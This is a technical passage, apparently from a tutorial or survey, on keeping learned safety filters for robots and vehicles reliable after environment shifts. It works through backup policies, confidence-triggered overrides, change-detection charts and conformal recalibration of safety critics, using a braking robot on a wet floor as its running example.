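| Slow down | Low speed makes failure less likely or less severe | With the old limit, the robot still hits the wall, at 0.82 m/s instead of 1.63 m/s |

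Handing control to a person is the least reliable choice while the machine is moving. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, 2017) calls handoffs to pilots notoriously prone to accidents. A person is more useful once the machine has stopped, to find the cause of the alarm and decide whether to restart.

Slowing down and tightening the limit work best together. The critic's error on the wet floor is 0.17·v² metres, so a limit of 0.17 m prevents the collision at 1 m/s. The robot moves more slowly, but it can still work fairly close to the wall. With a limit of 0.68 m and no speed cap, it could no longer reach a parcel half a metre from the wall, and it would still crash at 3 m/s.

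### When the backup policy shares the critic's error

Many safety filters follow the Simplex architecture, which pairs a fast but unverified controller with a simple, trusted one and a module that switches between them. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), the trusted controller typically performs a halt procedure or uses classical control, so it need not include learned components. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines the recoverable states as those from which this controller keeps the system within a safe set forever. A common switching rule shrinks that set by the furthest the state can move in one time step. For the robot cruising at 2 m/s with 0.1 s steps, this means switching at a value of 0.20 m instead of zero. This margin covers a one-step delay but not the 0.68 m error caused by water.

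Filters built on a learned critic often lack such an independent controller. In *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, the backup policy takes the action the critic scores highest. The paper presents this as the safest policy available but does not certify that it is safe. If a shift has made the critic wrong, the same error can affect both the decision to intervene and the backup action.

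How much an outdated critic matters after an alarm depends on the machine. The braking robot's best action is full braking on any floor, so the old critic gets only the timing wrong. The right amount of steering for a car in a bend depends on grip, so the steering can be wrong too. Designers can check the effect before deployment by running the backup policy alone under the shifts they expect, starting from states with plenty of margin.

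When the observations shift, the backup policy must also avoid relying on the faulty sensor. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) handles perception failures by always keeping a feasible plan to reach a recovery set, a set of states in which the machine can remain without knowing its full state. The robot is in such a set when it is stopped, because it can stay stopped without using its range sensor.

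Reloading an earlier version of the software does not help if the environment has changed. As *Who Improves the Robot?* points out, restoring an old policy cannot reverse a mechanical fault or a change in friction.

### Overriding the controller when confidence falls

Fisac and colleagues worked out a complete scheme in which the machine checks its safety model during operation and overrides the main controller when the model becomes doubtful. They put everything the model leaves out into an unknown disturbance d(x), which depends on the state. For a drone in vertical flight, d(x) is the measured vertical acceleration minus the acceleration that the model predicts for the motor command. The scheme has four steps:

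1. Fit a Gaussian process to the measured disturbances. This statistical model gives a mean d̄(x) and a standard deviation σ(x) at every state, with a larger σ(x) where readings are scarce.
2. Choose a probability p, such as 95%, and bound the disturbance at each state by d̄(x) ± z·σ(x), so that it lies inside with probability p. For one disturbance and p = 95%, z is 1.96.
3. Compute the safety value function V and its backup policy, assuming the worst disturbance within the bound.
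4. During operation, update the Gaussian process with new readings but keep the bound and V fixed. Calculate λ(x), the probability that the disturbance at the current state still lies within the old bound.

If the updated mean is m, the updated standard deviation is s, and the old bound runs from d₋ to d₊, then

λ(x) = Φ((d₊ − m)/s) − Φ((d₋ − m)/s)

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The main controller may act only while V(x) > 0 and λ(x) > λ₀. Otherwise the backup policy takes over. The threshold λ₀ lies between 0 and p, because λ(x) equals p everywhere immediately after V is computed.

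Suppose the bound is ±2 m/s², and new readings have reduced the standard deviation to 0.6 m/s². Then λ is 0.80 if the mean has moved to 1.5 m/s², and 0.31 if it has moved to 2.3 m/s². A threshold λ₀ of 0.5 therefore triggers the override roughly when the mean crosses the edge of the bound. If λ₀ is close to p, small deviations trigger the override, while a low λ₀ risks letting the disturbance leave the bound before the backup policy acts.

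Fisac and colleagues prefer the action that raises V the most, because the extra margin is valuable when the model may be wrong. A filter could instead apply the smallest correction that keeps V from falling.

λ(x) applies to a particular state, so unlike a control chart, it also shows which region to avoid. However, it does not directly set a false-alarm rate, and it depends on how the Gaussian process treats old data. If the model has 100 readings from the dry floor at some state, 10 equally noisy readings from the wet floor move its mean only about 9% of the way to the new value. For slowly changing conditions, Fisac and colleagues suggest adding time as an input so that old readings count for less. A sudden shift in a well-explored region needs the same precaution.

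### Retreating to higher values

The override can still keep the system safe when the model is wrong in some states. Fisac and colleagues prove that it is enough for the true disturbance to stay within the bound at every state on one level set of V, meaning all states where V(x) = α, for some α ≥ 0. The backup policy can then keep the system at values of α or more forever, whatever the model's errors outside that set.

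The proof relies on the system's path being continuous. To fall from a value above α to one below it, the system must pass through V = α. At that level, the true disturbance is within the bound, and the backup policy has an action that keeps V from falling under any such disturbance. V therefore cannot fall below α, so errors at lower values don't matter.

Suppose a puddle covers the last metre of an otherwise dry floor in front of the wall. The dry-floor critic is wrong inside the puddle, but it is right at every state with V = 1 m, because those states are all at least a metre from the wall. With its limit raised to 1 m, the filter starts braking a robot moving at 2 m/s when it is 1.34 m from the wall, and the robot stops at the edge of the puddle. This works without anyone knowing how slippery the water is. A limit of 0.5 m would fail, because the robot would start to brake inside the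 puddle with too little room to stop.

If the entire floor is wet, every level set includes moving states for which the model is wrong, so the theorem doesn't guarantee safety. Raising the limit can still help by adding distance, but then the operator needs an estimate of the critic's error.

Learned critics add two complications. A controller that acts in discrete steps can jump over a level set, so the model has to be right in a band at least as thick as the largest fall in value during one step. Discounting also weakens the argument, because even if the critic satisfies the discounted recursion exactly, the value can fall in one step by up to (1−γ)/γ times the gap between ℓ(x) and V(x). With a gap of 0.34 m, this is about 3 mm for γ = 0.99 and 4 cm for γ = 0.9. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* compensates for this by including (1−γ)·ℓ(x) in its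 switching threshold.

Ideally, the monitor would calculate the probability that at least one level set between zero and the current value is entirely correct, and override the controller when this probability becomes too low. This would put a lower bound on the probability of staying safe for all time. But the calculation involves a joint normal distribution over many states, and the numerical methods available to Fisac and colleagues could handle only about 25 points efficiently, such as five points on each of five level sets.

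They also propose a lower bound that takes less computation and examines one level set at a time, with about 25 points on each. That is sparse for a machine with six state variables, because its level sets are five-dimensional and a grid with only two points per dimension would have 32. Their experiments instead used the local confidence λ(x), which guarantees only that, with probability at least λ(x), the backup policy keeps V from falling at the current state.

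### The quadrotor and the fan

Fisac and colleagues tested the scheme on small quadrotors that learned to follow a changing target height between the floor and a ceiling at 2.8 m. The state consisted of height and vertical speed. In the main test, the model allowed for disturbances of up to ±2 m/s². About 45 seconds into the flight, the experimenters switched on a fan on the floor. It was aimed sideways and slightly upward, so its effect grew as the quadrotor descended.

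Without the confidence check, the quadrotor followed its target into the airflow and hit the ground several times. With the check, the backup policy took over near the floor and kept the quadrotor out of the disturbed region for the rest of the flight. When the target entered the airflow a second time, the backup policy took over again.

The test compares single flights, so it gives no failure rate. Its conditions also suited the method well, because the disturbance was local, it grew gradually as the quadrotor descended, and the air above was undisturbed. The backup action was simple too, because thrust adds directly to acceleration in the vertical flight model, which makes full thrust the best action whenever a higher upward speed would raise V. The quadrotor could therefore choose the right action near the floor even if the values of V were inaccurate.

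In another flight, the computer rebuilt the disturbance model after only 10 seconds of data. The new bound was too narrow, which made the safe set too large. The confidence check detected that the measured disturbances kept approaching the edge of the bound, and the backup policy intervened several times. After 20 seconds of data, the computer produced a better model and the interventions stopped. The check is therefore worth keeping on after a repair, when a critic based on little new data may overestimate safety.

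### Resetting to a known controller

Holzapfel, Brunzema and Trimpe (2023), in *Event-Triggered Safe Bayesian Optimization on Quadcopters*, avoid relying on an outdated model by discarding it. Their method, ETSO, tunes four gains of a quadcopter's position controller. After each flight, it records how closely the quadcopter followed its path and uses a Gaussian process to predict which other gains are safe to try. ETSO raises an alarm when

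|Ĵ − μ| > ¾·√ρ·σ + ¼·w

where Ĵ is the measured performance, μ and σ are the predicted mean and standard deviation, and w allows for measurement noise. Both ρ and w grow with the number of flights since the last reset. The theoretical threshold has no factors of ¾ and ¼, but it grows so large over time that it could miss real changes.

After an alarm, ETSO deletes all data except that from the latest flight, returns to the gains in the manufacturer's firmware, and starts exploring again from those gains, which do not depend on anything learned before the change. The safety proof still relies on strong assumptions: the firmware gains must work in every condition the quadcopter may encounter, the monitor must detect every relevant change, and the gains in use when a change occurs must not cause a crash before the alarm. A wet floor violates the last assumption for a robot moving at 2 m/s near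 the wall.

Holzapfel and colleagues compared ETSO with SafeOpt, an existing method that assumes nothing changes. In simulation, they multiplied the gains of the quadcopter's attitude controller by 0.65 partway through. SafeOpt crashed in all 50 runs when it kept exploring, but did not crash when it had stopped exploring after 15 flights. ETSO did not crash either. This suggests that the greatest danger came from trying new gains based on old data, so pausing exploration is a sensible first response for any machine that is still learning.

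On real quadcopters with the gains multiplied by 0.40, each version of SafeOpt crashed in 2 of 10 runs, and ETSO crashed in none. A method with a true crash rate of 20% would complete 10 runs without a crash about 11% of the time, so the hardware result is weak evidence on its own.

### Comparing the speed of change with the speed of recovery

A response also has to stay in effect until the repair is finished. *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) proposes restricting a learning agent when conditions are about to change faster than it can recover. One network summarizes recent transitions as a point in a learned space, and a second forecasts where that point will be ten updates later. The demand A is the distance between the current and forecast points. The capacity C is a chosen quantile of the sizes of the changes in training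 after which the agent brought its rate of safety violations back below a target within a set time. When A/C exceeds 1, the filter lowers the risk it permits in proportion to the excess and replaces any action above the new limit with the least risky one.

In a simulated motorway merge with changing traffic, violations in the 1,000 steps after a change fell from 6.9% with no safety mechanism to 5.1% with the filter and 4.4% when the agent also received a penalty during learning. Between 3,000 and 5,000 steps after a change, the filter alone had the lowest rate, 3.1%, compared with 7.0% for no mechanism. But the traffic changed with a probability of 50% at every step, so each 1,000-step window contained about 500 further changes. The experiment therefore shows fewer violations with the filter under constant change, but not how the agent recovers from a single shift. Tomashevskiy also does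 not report task performance, so it is unknown how the added caution affected it.

Comparing forecast changes with the filter's reserve is useful for wear, but a forecast cannot predict a spilled bucket. Suppose worn tyres lengthen the robot's stopping distance by 1 mm per approach, detection takes 40 approaches, and recalibration takes another 20. The filter then needs a reserve of 6 cm. If it has only 4 cm, the reserve is used up by the time the alarm sounds, so the robot has to slow down immediately.

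### Warnings before stops

A single limit has to be high, because every false alarm stops the machine. With two limits, the lower one can trigger a milder response, such as slowing down, and the higher one a stop. The robot's CUSUM with k = 0.5 could give a warning at 4 and stop the robot at 8. False warnings would come about once in 338 approaches and false stops about once in 19,100. A false warning lasts roughly 10 approaches, until the sum falls back to zero, so the robot would spend about 3% of its normal operation at reduced speed.

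In the series worked by hand, where dust settles on the floor, the warning comes on the sixth dusty approach and the stop about five approaches later. During those five approaches, the critic's error is only 2 cm at 1 m/s, compared with 9 cm at 2 m/s. A large shift should stop the robot without a warning first. An additional rule could do this by stopping the robot as soon as one residual exceeds 3.72 standard deviations. Water on the floor would then usually trigger a stop after the first brake test. Together, the two rules cause a false stop about once in 6,600 approaches.

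Slowing down also weakens the evidence of a shift. At 1 m/s, a 0.1 s brake test on the wet floor gives a residual of 0.060 m, compared with 0.127 m at the higher speed. But a slow robot has room to brake to a standstill, which takes 0.25 m and gives a total residual of 0.17 m. This longer test needs its own reference data.

The filter can also respond gradually. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) blends the commands of the two controllers, because sudden switching can disturb sensitive systems such as pacemakers. Blending suits actions like braking, where more is safer, but is dangerous when one controller steers left around an obstacle and the other steers right, since the average leads straight into it.

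*Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (Borquez and Fisac, 2026) varies the filter's caution instead. In its simulated car race, the filter limits how much of its remaining clearance the car may use up in one step, from 8% at the most cautious setting to 55% at the most permissive. The filter was set for a friction coefficient of 1.05, and the experimenters lowered the actual coefficient to 0.6 without changing the filter. The car drove 60 laps at each setting under each friction level.

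| Filter setting | Lap time at normal friction | Lap time at low friction | Crashes at low friction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cautious | 31.4 s | 31.3 s | 0 |
| Always permissive | 30.4 s | 31.9 s | 10 |
| Adjusted to confidence | 30.2 s | 30.8 s | 0 |

Permanent caution added only about one second per lap at normal friction, so it is a reasonable choice where a small loss of speed is acceptable. The adjusted filter avoided this slowdown, but its confidence score measured how familiar the laser scans looked and could not detect friction. The filter became cautious at sharp corners because training had not included them, and low grip happened to matter most there. On a familiar track, the score might stay high even if the surface were slippery. A residual-based warning could adjust the filter in the same way, though Borquez and Fisac did not test this.

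### Returning to normal operation

Systems differ in how readily they return control to the main controller. In Fisac and colleagues' scheme, the main controller resumes as soon as confidence recovers. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* does not allow a return after a fault, although its monitor sometimes triggers the fallback unnecessarily. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019) uses a separate condition for switching back, and *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) requires the system to be safe and stable first.

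Returning control as soon as an indicator improves can cause rapid switching back and forth, which Fisac and colleagues observed near the edge of the safe set in an early flight. Requiring a higher safety value to return control than to take it away prevents much of this. So does a minimum time in each mode, which *SL1-Simplex* (2020) imposes on the controllers of a self-driving car. Confidence can also recover only because the machine has moved away from the problem, as when the quadrotor climbed out of the airflow while the fan was still running. An operator can therefore keep the affected aisle closed while letting a robot resume work in the others.

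A quiet monitor is not enough evidence that the floor is back to normal, because a robot that drives slowly after an alarm never brakes hard enough to reveal a wet floor. The operator therefore needs to run brake tests where the alarm occurred. If the floor is back to normal, each test adds an average of δ²/2 nats of evidence against a remaining shift of δ standard deviations. Reaching evidence of 100 to 1, or 4.6 nats, takes about nine tests for a shift of one standard deviation, about six for the dust shift, and about one for the water shift. If the odds after the alarm were 10 to 1 in favor of a shift, this evidence changes them to 10 to 1 in favor of a normal floor.

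The failure count during restricted operation is weak evidence of whether the main controller is safe, because the filter may have prevented failures. *Who Improves the Robot?* recommends recording both the proposed and the executed action, so that frequent corrections remain visible. It also warns that raising the alarm limit only to reduce interventions can hide declining safety.

If somebody has dried the floor and the test results are normal, the old critic is valid again and the robot can return to full speed, with a head start on its CUSUM for the first approaches. If the cause remains, as with worn tyres, more tests will only confirm the shift, so the speed cap and the tighter limit have to stay until the operator has corrected the critic.

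## Recalibrating the critic's output

If the cause of an alarm remains, the easiest repair is to correct the critic's output without changing the network. The filter lowers each predicted margin, or raises each predicted probability of failure, by as much as recent outcomes require. Moving the filter's limit has the same effect. This works as long as the critic still ranks states correctly by danger and only the scale of its values is wrong.

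A critic that predicts a probability of failure is calibrated if 5% of the states it scores at 5% lead to failure, and likewise for every other score. For a margin critic, it is enough for safety to meet a one-sided standard, under which the backup policy's actual margin falls short of the prediction in only a small share of runs, such as 5%.

### Collecting fresh outcomes

Both kinds of correction need complete runs in the changed environment, from a range of starting states, under the policy that the critic evaluates, such as the backup policy. For the braking robot, a line on an open floor can replace the wall, so that a failure does no damage. States from the same run have related outcomes, so each run should supply one data point. Tabbara and colleagues, for example, draw one state at random from each run.

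A discounted failure critic's correct output can be as low as 0.31 even when failure is certain, as in the earlier example. Recalibrating the critic on yes-or-no outcomes turns its corrected output into an ordinary probability, so the old threshold ε no longer applies and the designer has to choose a new one.

### Shifting every score by the same amount

Suppose states scored at 5% now fail 15% of the time. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1−p)), which is −2.94 for 5% and −1.73 for 15%. An intercept correction adds the difference, 1.21, to the log-odds of every score, which multiplies the odds of failure by 3.35. A score of 2% becomes 6.4%. If the filter should intervene at a risk of 10%, it now has to intervene at a raw score of 3.2%, which the correction turns into 10%.

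When the fresh outcomes come from states with different scores, the operator chooses the constant that makes the corrected probabilities add up to the observed number of failures. The precision of this constant depends mainly on the number of failures. The table is for the case where all outcomes come from states scored at 5%.

| Fresh outcomes | Failures | 95% interval for the correction | Raw limit for a 10% risk |
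|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7 or 8 | 0.43 to 1.99 | 6.7% to 1.5% |
| 200 | 30 | 0.82 to 1.60 | 4.7% to 2.2% |
| 1,000 | 150 | 1.04 to 1.38 | 3.8% to 2.7% |

With 200 outcomes, a cautious operator would set the raw limit at 2.2% and raise it as more data arrive.

The correction assumes that the shift multiplies the odds of failure by the same factor in every state. This assumption fails when there is water on the floor, which greatly raises the odds of failure for a robot moving fast near a wall but makes no difference to one standing still.

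### Changing the slope or the whole curve

A slope correction has two parameters:

corrected log-odds = a + b·(raw log-odds)

If states scored at 1% now fail 6% of the time and states scored at 20% fail 30% of the time, the line through these two points on the log-odds scale has slope b = 0.59 and intercept a = −0.02. A slope below 1 means the raw scores are too far apart. A risk of 10% now corresponds to a raw score of 2.5%. Fitting only the intercept, to equal numbers of states from both groups, would put the raw limit for 10% risk at 5.1%, where the line gives a risk of about 15%.

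With 100 outcomes at each of the two scores, the standard error of b is 0.15, which is enough to distinguish 0.59 from 1. The spread of the scores matters as much as the number of outcomes. If all the outcomes come from states scored near 5%, they cannot determine the slope, so only the intercept is safe to fit.

Isotonic regression can fit any curve that never decreases. Whenever a higher-scoring group of states fails less often than the group below it, the method merges the two and assigns both their average failure rate. This example has 100 outcomes at each score.

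| Raw score | Failures | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 2% |
| 2% | 7 | 6% |
| 5% | 5 | 6% |
| 10% | 18 | 18% |
| 20% | 31 | 31% |

The corrected risk passes 10% at a raw score between 5% and 10%. The data do not show exactly where, so the filter should intervene at any score above 5%. Even with 500 outcomes, the estimate of 18% has a standard error of 4 percentage points. A few hundred outcomes near the filter's limit are therefore more useful than thousands spread over harmless states.

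Isotonic regression can dangerously underestimate risk at the safe end of the scale. If the 150 runs with the lowest scores contain no failures, the method assigns those states a risk of exactly zero. But with a true risk of 2%, 150 runs would still contain no failures about one time in twenty.

### Subtracting an offset from the margin

For a margin critic, split conformal prediction gives an offset without assuming any shape for the distribution of the errors. The error of a run is the predicted margin minus the margin that the backup policy achieved. With n fresh errors and a permitted miss rate of α, the operator sorts the errors and subtracts the one with rank

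⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉

from every later prediction, where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 errors and a miss rate of 5%, that is the 95th smallest. If the next error comes from the same conditions, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places among the 99 old ones, so it exceeds the 95th smallest with a probability of at most 5%. With fewer than 19 errors, the required rank is larger than n, and the method gives no finite offset.

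The 5% miss rate is an average over all the sets of 99 errors the operator might have collected. Tabbara and colleagues point out that the coverage for any one set follows a Beta distribution. Here that distribution is Beta(95, 5), so about one set in 40 gives a true miss rate above 10%.

The 5% is also an average over states, and the misses can all fall in the most dangerous ones. On the wet floor, the critic's error is 0.17·v² metres. If the robot's speed is uniformly distributed between 1 and 2 m/s, the offset is about 0.65 m, ignoring noise. At 1 m/s, this is 0.48 m more than necessary. Every miss occurs above 1.95 m/s, where a collision would do the most damage.

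In this case, dividing each error by v² before sorting solves the problem, because the offset then matches the error at every speed. The test still needs fast runs, since the operator cannot confirm from stops at 1 m/s alone that the error keeps growing with the square of the speed.

### Offsets for an ensemble of safety filters

Tabbara and colleagues applied a conformal offset to learned safety values in a simulated highway overtaking task, where a car had to pass a slower vehicle while avoiding one in the oncoming lane. They trained five critics, each with its own backup policy, from different random initial weights. To calibrate each critic, they ran its backup policy from 10,000 states and recorded how far the predicted value exceeded the value achieved. The filter switched to the backup policy when the predicted value minus the offset was zero or less.

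They also combined the five critics. The main controller kept control if at least one critic's value was positive after its offset was applied. Otherwise, the backup policy of the critic with the highest corrected value took over. The results below are for a miss rate of 6%, with 50 trials each.

| Filter | Offset | Trials with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46% |
| Critic 1 | 1.61 | 8% |
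| Critic 2 | 2.37 | 22% |
| Critic 3 | 0.87 | 2% |
| Critic 4 | 1.04 | 4% |
| Critic 5 | 1.16 | 6% |
| Ensemble, choosing again at every step | – | 4% |
| Ensemble, keeping its first choice | – | 6% |

The ensemble's 4% violation rate and the best critic's 2% represent two violations and one, too few to show which performs better. The ensemble's main benefit is protection against a bad critic when nobody knows in advance which one is bad. However, its rule of choosing the highest of five corrected values weakens the statistical guarantee. Each critic's corrected value is too high up to 6% of the time, so the highest of the five could be too high up to 30% of the time.

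Critic 2 had the largest offset and the most violations. A large offset makes the filter switch to the backup policy earlier, when the other vehicles and the road edges are still far away. The backup policy had trained mostly on states close to danger, so its actions farther away could be unsafe. Lowering the permitted miss rate, which increases every offset, also did not steadily reduce violations. Tabbara and colleagues attribute this to the backup policy's unsafe actions in unfamiliar states and to the small number of trials. A larger offset is therefore not necessarily safer for a machine that has to steer, and the backup policy needs testing at the new switching point.

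Tabbara and colleagues computed the achieved value with the discounted recursion, so the offset does not correct the optimism that discounting adds. An operator can avoid this problem by comparing predictions with the smallest measured margin. They also add a second check, which counts real violations of the complete system. If k of N fresh runs fail, the probability that the next run is safe follows Beta(N−k, k+1). By this formula, two violations in 50 trials are compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 12%. The environment never changed in their study, so after an environment shift, a team would have to repeat both steps with new data.

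### Letting the offset follow the errors

Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, changes the working miss rate after every outcome:

α(t+1) = α(t) + η·(α − miss)

Here α is the target, α(t) is the rate that currently determines the offset, η is a step size, and miss is 1 if the machine kept less margin than the corrected prediction and 0 otherwise. With a target of 5% and η = 0.01, a miss lowers α(t) from 0.05 to 0.0405. With 99 reference errors, the offset then moves from the 95th smallest error to the 96th. A run without a miss raises α(t) by 0.0005, so 19 such runs cancel one miss.

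With these settings, the update keeps total misses to at most about six more than 5% of the runs, whatever the environment does and however long the machine operates. But this guarantee covers only the long-run average, so it can be of little use, as the example of the braking robot on the wet floor shows.

Suppose all 99 reference errors come from the dry floor and are at most 0.1 m, while every approach at 2 m/s now has an error of 0.68 m. The first five approaches are all misses, because even the largest dry error is too small an offset. After the fifth miss, α(t) is 0.0025, which is too low for any finite offset, so the filter brakes on every approach. After 15 approaches without a miss, α(t) is back at 0.01, so the filter returns to the largest dry error and the robot again brakes too late. From then on, each miss is followed by 19 needless stops. The miss rate settles at exactly 5%,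 although every finite offset the filter uses is too small.

Updating the reference errors fixes this. If each new error replaces the oldest one, the offset is about right after three wet approaches. But by then the robot would have braked too late three times, so the response to the alarm has to continue until the offset is about right.

A larger η makes the filter react faster but also overreact to ordinary misses. At η = 0.05, a single miss on the dry floor would make it brake on the next three approaches. The filter can also react too slowly after an easy period. If the robot drives slowly for 400 approaches without a miss, α(t) climbs from 0.05 to 0.25. When fast driving on a wet floor follows, it takes 26 misses, with the original reference errors, before the filter brakes every time. An upper limit on α(t) prevents this.

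### Adaptive shielding when friction or mass changes

*Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) combines an adaptive conformal bound with a dynamics model that adjusts itself. The model predicts the next state as a weighted sum of the outputs of fixed neural networks. It recalculates the weights from recent transitions by least squares, which is quick enough to do during operation and requires no retraining.

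The shield activates only when the robot is near an obstacle. It gets several candidate actions from the policy, predicts the clearance after each one, and subtracts a margin based on recent prediction errors. It then picks at random among the safest actions that still have positive clearance. If there are none, it picks the action with the highest score. The shield gives the least protection during the first 100 steps of each episode, when the system has the least data on the new dynamics, because the system is only collecting errors and applies no conformal bound.

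The tests used two simulated robots, each with four tasks such as reaching a goal among obstacles. Gravity, friction, mass, damping and inertia changed from episode to episode, ranging from 0.3 to 1.7 times their normal values in training. The test for unfamiliar conditions used ranges of 0.15 to 0.3 and 1.7 to 2.5 times normal, and added more obstacles. The target miss rate for the state predictions was 2%.

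Kwon and colleagues report that the full method, which also penalizes risky actions during training, consistently balanced reward and safety well under unfamiliar conditions. The shield was active 7 to 29% of the time, depending on the task. In the slowest task, an episode took 6.5 s of computing instead of 4.7 s.

In a separate comparison, the full method with 10 candidate actions had a lower violation rate than the basic learning algorithm in four of the eight robot-and-task combinations and a higher rate in the other four. Violations fell from 2.23% to 1.84% of steps when the car drove to a goal but rose from 0.60% to 0.86% when it pushed an object. Most of the eight differences are small compared with the variation between the three training seeds. Kwon and colleagues found no consistent benefit from more candidates, and they attribute this to large prediction errors, which can make the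 safety scores misleading.

Their theorem bounds the long-run violation rate by δ + ε·(1−δ), where δ is the miss rate of the predictions and ε is how often no action passes the check. With δ at 2%, an ε of 10% raises the bound to 11.8%. The shield also checks only one or two steps ahead. A robot moving at 2 m/s on a wet floor, half a metre from a wall, would pass a one-step check even though it needs 1.02 m to stop. The method is therefore a way to keep a dynamics model calibrated, but a fast vehicle still needs a safety critic to assess risk further ahead.

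### Reusing errors from before the shift

Few new errors are available just after an alarm, but old errors can be reused with weights if the shift has changed only how often each state occurs. Each old error's weight is the density ratio, which is the probability of its state now divided by the probability before the shift. The offset is then a weighted quantile.

Suppose that 80 of 100 old errors come from slow approaches and 20 from fast ones, and that every fast error is larger than every slow one. The ordinary offset for a 5% miss rate is the 16th smallest fast error. If a new schedule makes half of the approaches fast, slow errors get a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and fast ones 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, which raises the offset to the 19th smallest fast error. Unequal weights also reduce precision, as these 100 errors are equivalent to only about 64 equally weighted ones.

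The operator knows the weights here because the schedule determines them. The guarantee is weaker when the weights are estimated from data. *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Jin and Egami, 2026) shows the same difference for deciding which people should receive a treatment. Its guarantee holds for any sample size in randomized experiments, where the treatment probabilities are known. With estimated weights, the guarantee holds only in the limit of large samples, and only if at least one of two statistical models is correct. Estimated density ratios can also fail in practice, as they did on text classifiers in a test described later.

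Reweighting the old data cannot correct for water on the floor, because the robot visits the same states as before but braking has a different result, and the old data contain no example of it.

A designer who cannot model the shift can still allow for its size. If the total variation distance between the old and new error distributions is at most r, no event's probability has risen by more than r, so adding r to the required coverage compensates for the shift. With 99 errors, a miss rate of 5% and r = 3%, the operator subtracts the 98th smallest error instead of the 95th. Once r reaches 5%, the required coverage is 100%, and no number of old errors can guarantee an offset. On the wet floor, r is close to 100%, because almost every fast stop has an error that was practically impossible before.

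The Lévy–Prokhorov distance suits that case better. It allows every error to grow by up to some amount and a small share of errors to change arbitrarily. If friction never falls below 0.2, no error at speeds up to 2 m/s can grow by more than 0.68 m, so adding 0.68 m to the old offset covers the increase. The guarantee then depends on the designer having judged the minimum friction correctly.

### Robust conformal planning

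A bound wide enough for every possible shift makes a machine very slow or cautious. *When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh et al., 2026) narrows the bound by measuring something that indicates which shift has occurred. In the paper's simulation, a vehicle drives along a two-lane corridor with two other moving agents and measures how fast they move sideways. A generative model then produces artificial prediction errors typical of that speed. The vehicle calculates its safety distances from these errors and widens the distances to allow for the difference between artificial and real errors. The method calibrates predictions of where the other agents will go, not a safety critic.

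The experiment used ten environments with increasingly large shifts. The generative model was trained on five, and four methods were tested on all ten with a target coverage of 90%.

| Source of the errors | Widening | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original environment | None | Frequent collisions when the vehicle planned only once |
| Generative model | None | Some collisions when the vehicle planned only once |
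| Generative model | Estimated from test data | Almost no collisions; coverage on target |
| Generative model | Calculated from a theoretical bound | Almost no collisions; coverage on target |

Replanning at every time step prevented many collisions even where coverage was too low. A low collision rate is therefore weak evidence that the offsets are right, so an operator should check coverage separately.

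Rahaman and colleagues chose this approach because the guarantees of adaptive conformal methods hold only on average over time. Their own guarantee covers a whole run, but it depends on a correct bound on the remaining difference. They estimate this bound from some data from the new conditions or similar ones. Computing time may also be a problem. Planning alone took 42 ms per step, and the total with 500 to 1,000 artificial errors stayed below 0.5 s. A total near 0.5 s would be far too long for the simulation's 0.125 s steps.

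For the braking robot, a moisture sensor could serve the same purpose as the sideways speed. The operator would collect errors at several moisture levels and use the sensor reading to choose the offset. The robot could then start braking earlier on its first wet approach, without needing any misses to trigger the change.

A fixed offset calibrated under normal conditions can also help somewhat. In *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control*, Beirami and Islam (2026) calibrated a one-step airspeed predictor for a simulated F-16 in undisturbed flight and then left it unchanged. A shield used the predictor to choose throttle settings that would keep the airspeed within a required band. Under the strongest disturbances, 19 of 20 runs met the requirement with this shield, 15 with a simple limit on throttle changes, and 12 without a shield. The difference between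 19 and 15 could easily be chance. The calibration covers only undisturbed flight, so the results under disturbance are encouraging but carry no guarantee, although Beirami and Islam describe them as a strong probabilistic guarantee under distribution shift.

### States in the wrong order

A correction that is a nondecreasing function of the critic's output alone cannot reverse the critic's ranking of any two states, but a shift can change which of them is safer. In the table, the dry-floor critic ranks the first state as safer than the second, but on the wet floor the first is lost and the second is still safe.

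| State | Critic's value | True value on the wet floor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 m from the wall at 2 m/s | +0.46 m | −0.22 m |
| 0.4 m from the wall at 1 m/s | +0.32 m | +0.15 m |

Any constant offset large enough to rule out the first state also rules out the second, so the robot stays safe but can no longer do slow work near the wall. An offset that grows with v² classifies both states correctly because it uses the speed as well as the critic's output, but the designer has to know which variable the error depends on.

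Before fitting a correction, the operator can use fresh outcomes to check whether the critic still ranks runs correctly. For a failure critic, this means pairing every failed run with every successful one and calculating the share of pairs in which the failed run had the higher score. A critic with no ability to rank runs scores 50%, and no increasing correction can change the share, because it leaves the order of the scores the same. If the share has dropped from 90% to 55%, recalibration will mostly push all the scores towards the average failure rate. If 10% of runs fail, a critic that gives every state a 10% risk is perfectly calibrated, but a filter cannot use it to tell safe actions from dangerous ones.

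### Recalibration that hides drift

Continuous recalibration can keep a control chart from detecting a shift, just as a constantly updated reference mean can. Suppose the software subtracts a running average of the brake test's residuals, giving each new one a weight of 0.2. Dust then raises the raw residual by 1.27 standard deviations. The corrected residual starts at 1.27 but falls by a fifth with each approach, to 1.02, 0.81 and 0.65. Ignoring noise, a CUSUM with k = 0.5 and a limit of 4 rises only to 1.8 before falling back to zero. On the raw residuals, it passes the limit on the sixth dusty approach.

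The chart should therefore use the raw residual, with the mean and spread from the original reference data. The size of the correction is a good alternative. In this example the correction equals the EWMA described earlier, so it also passes the limit of 0.9 on the sixth dusty approach. For adaptive conformal inference, the operator can chart the offset in metres. The working rate α(t) is less suitable because it returns to its target once new reference errors have absorbed the shift.

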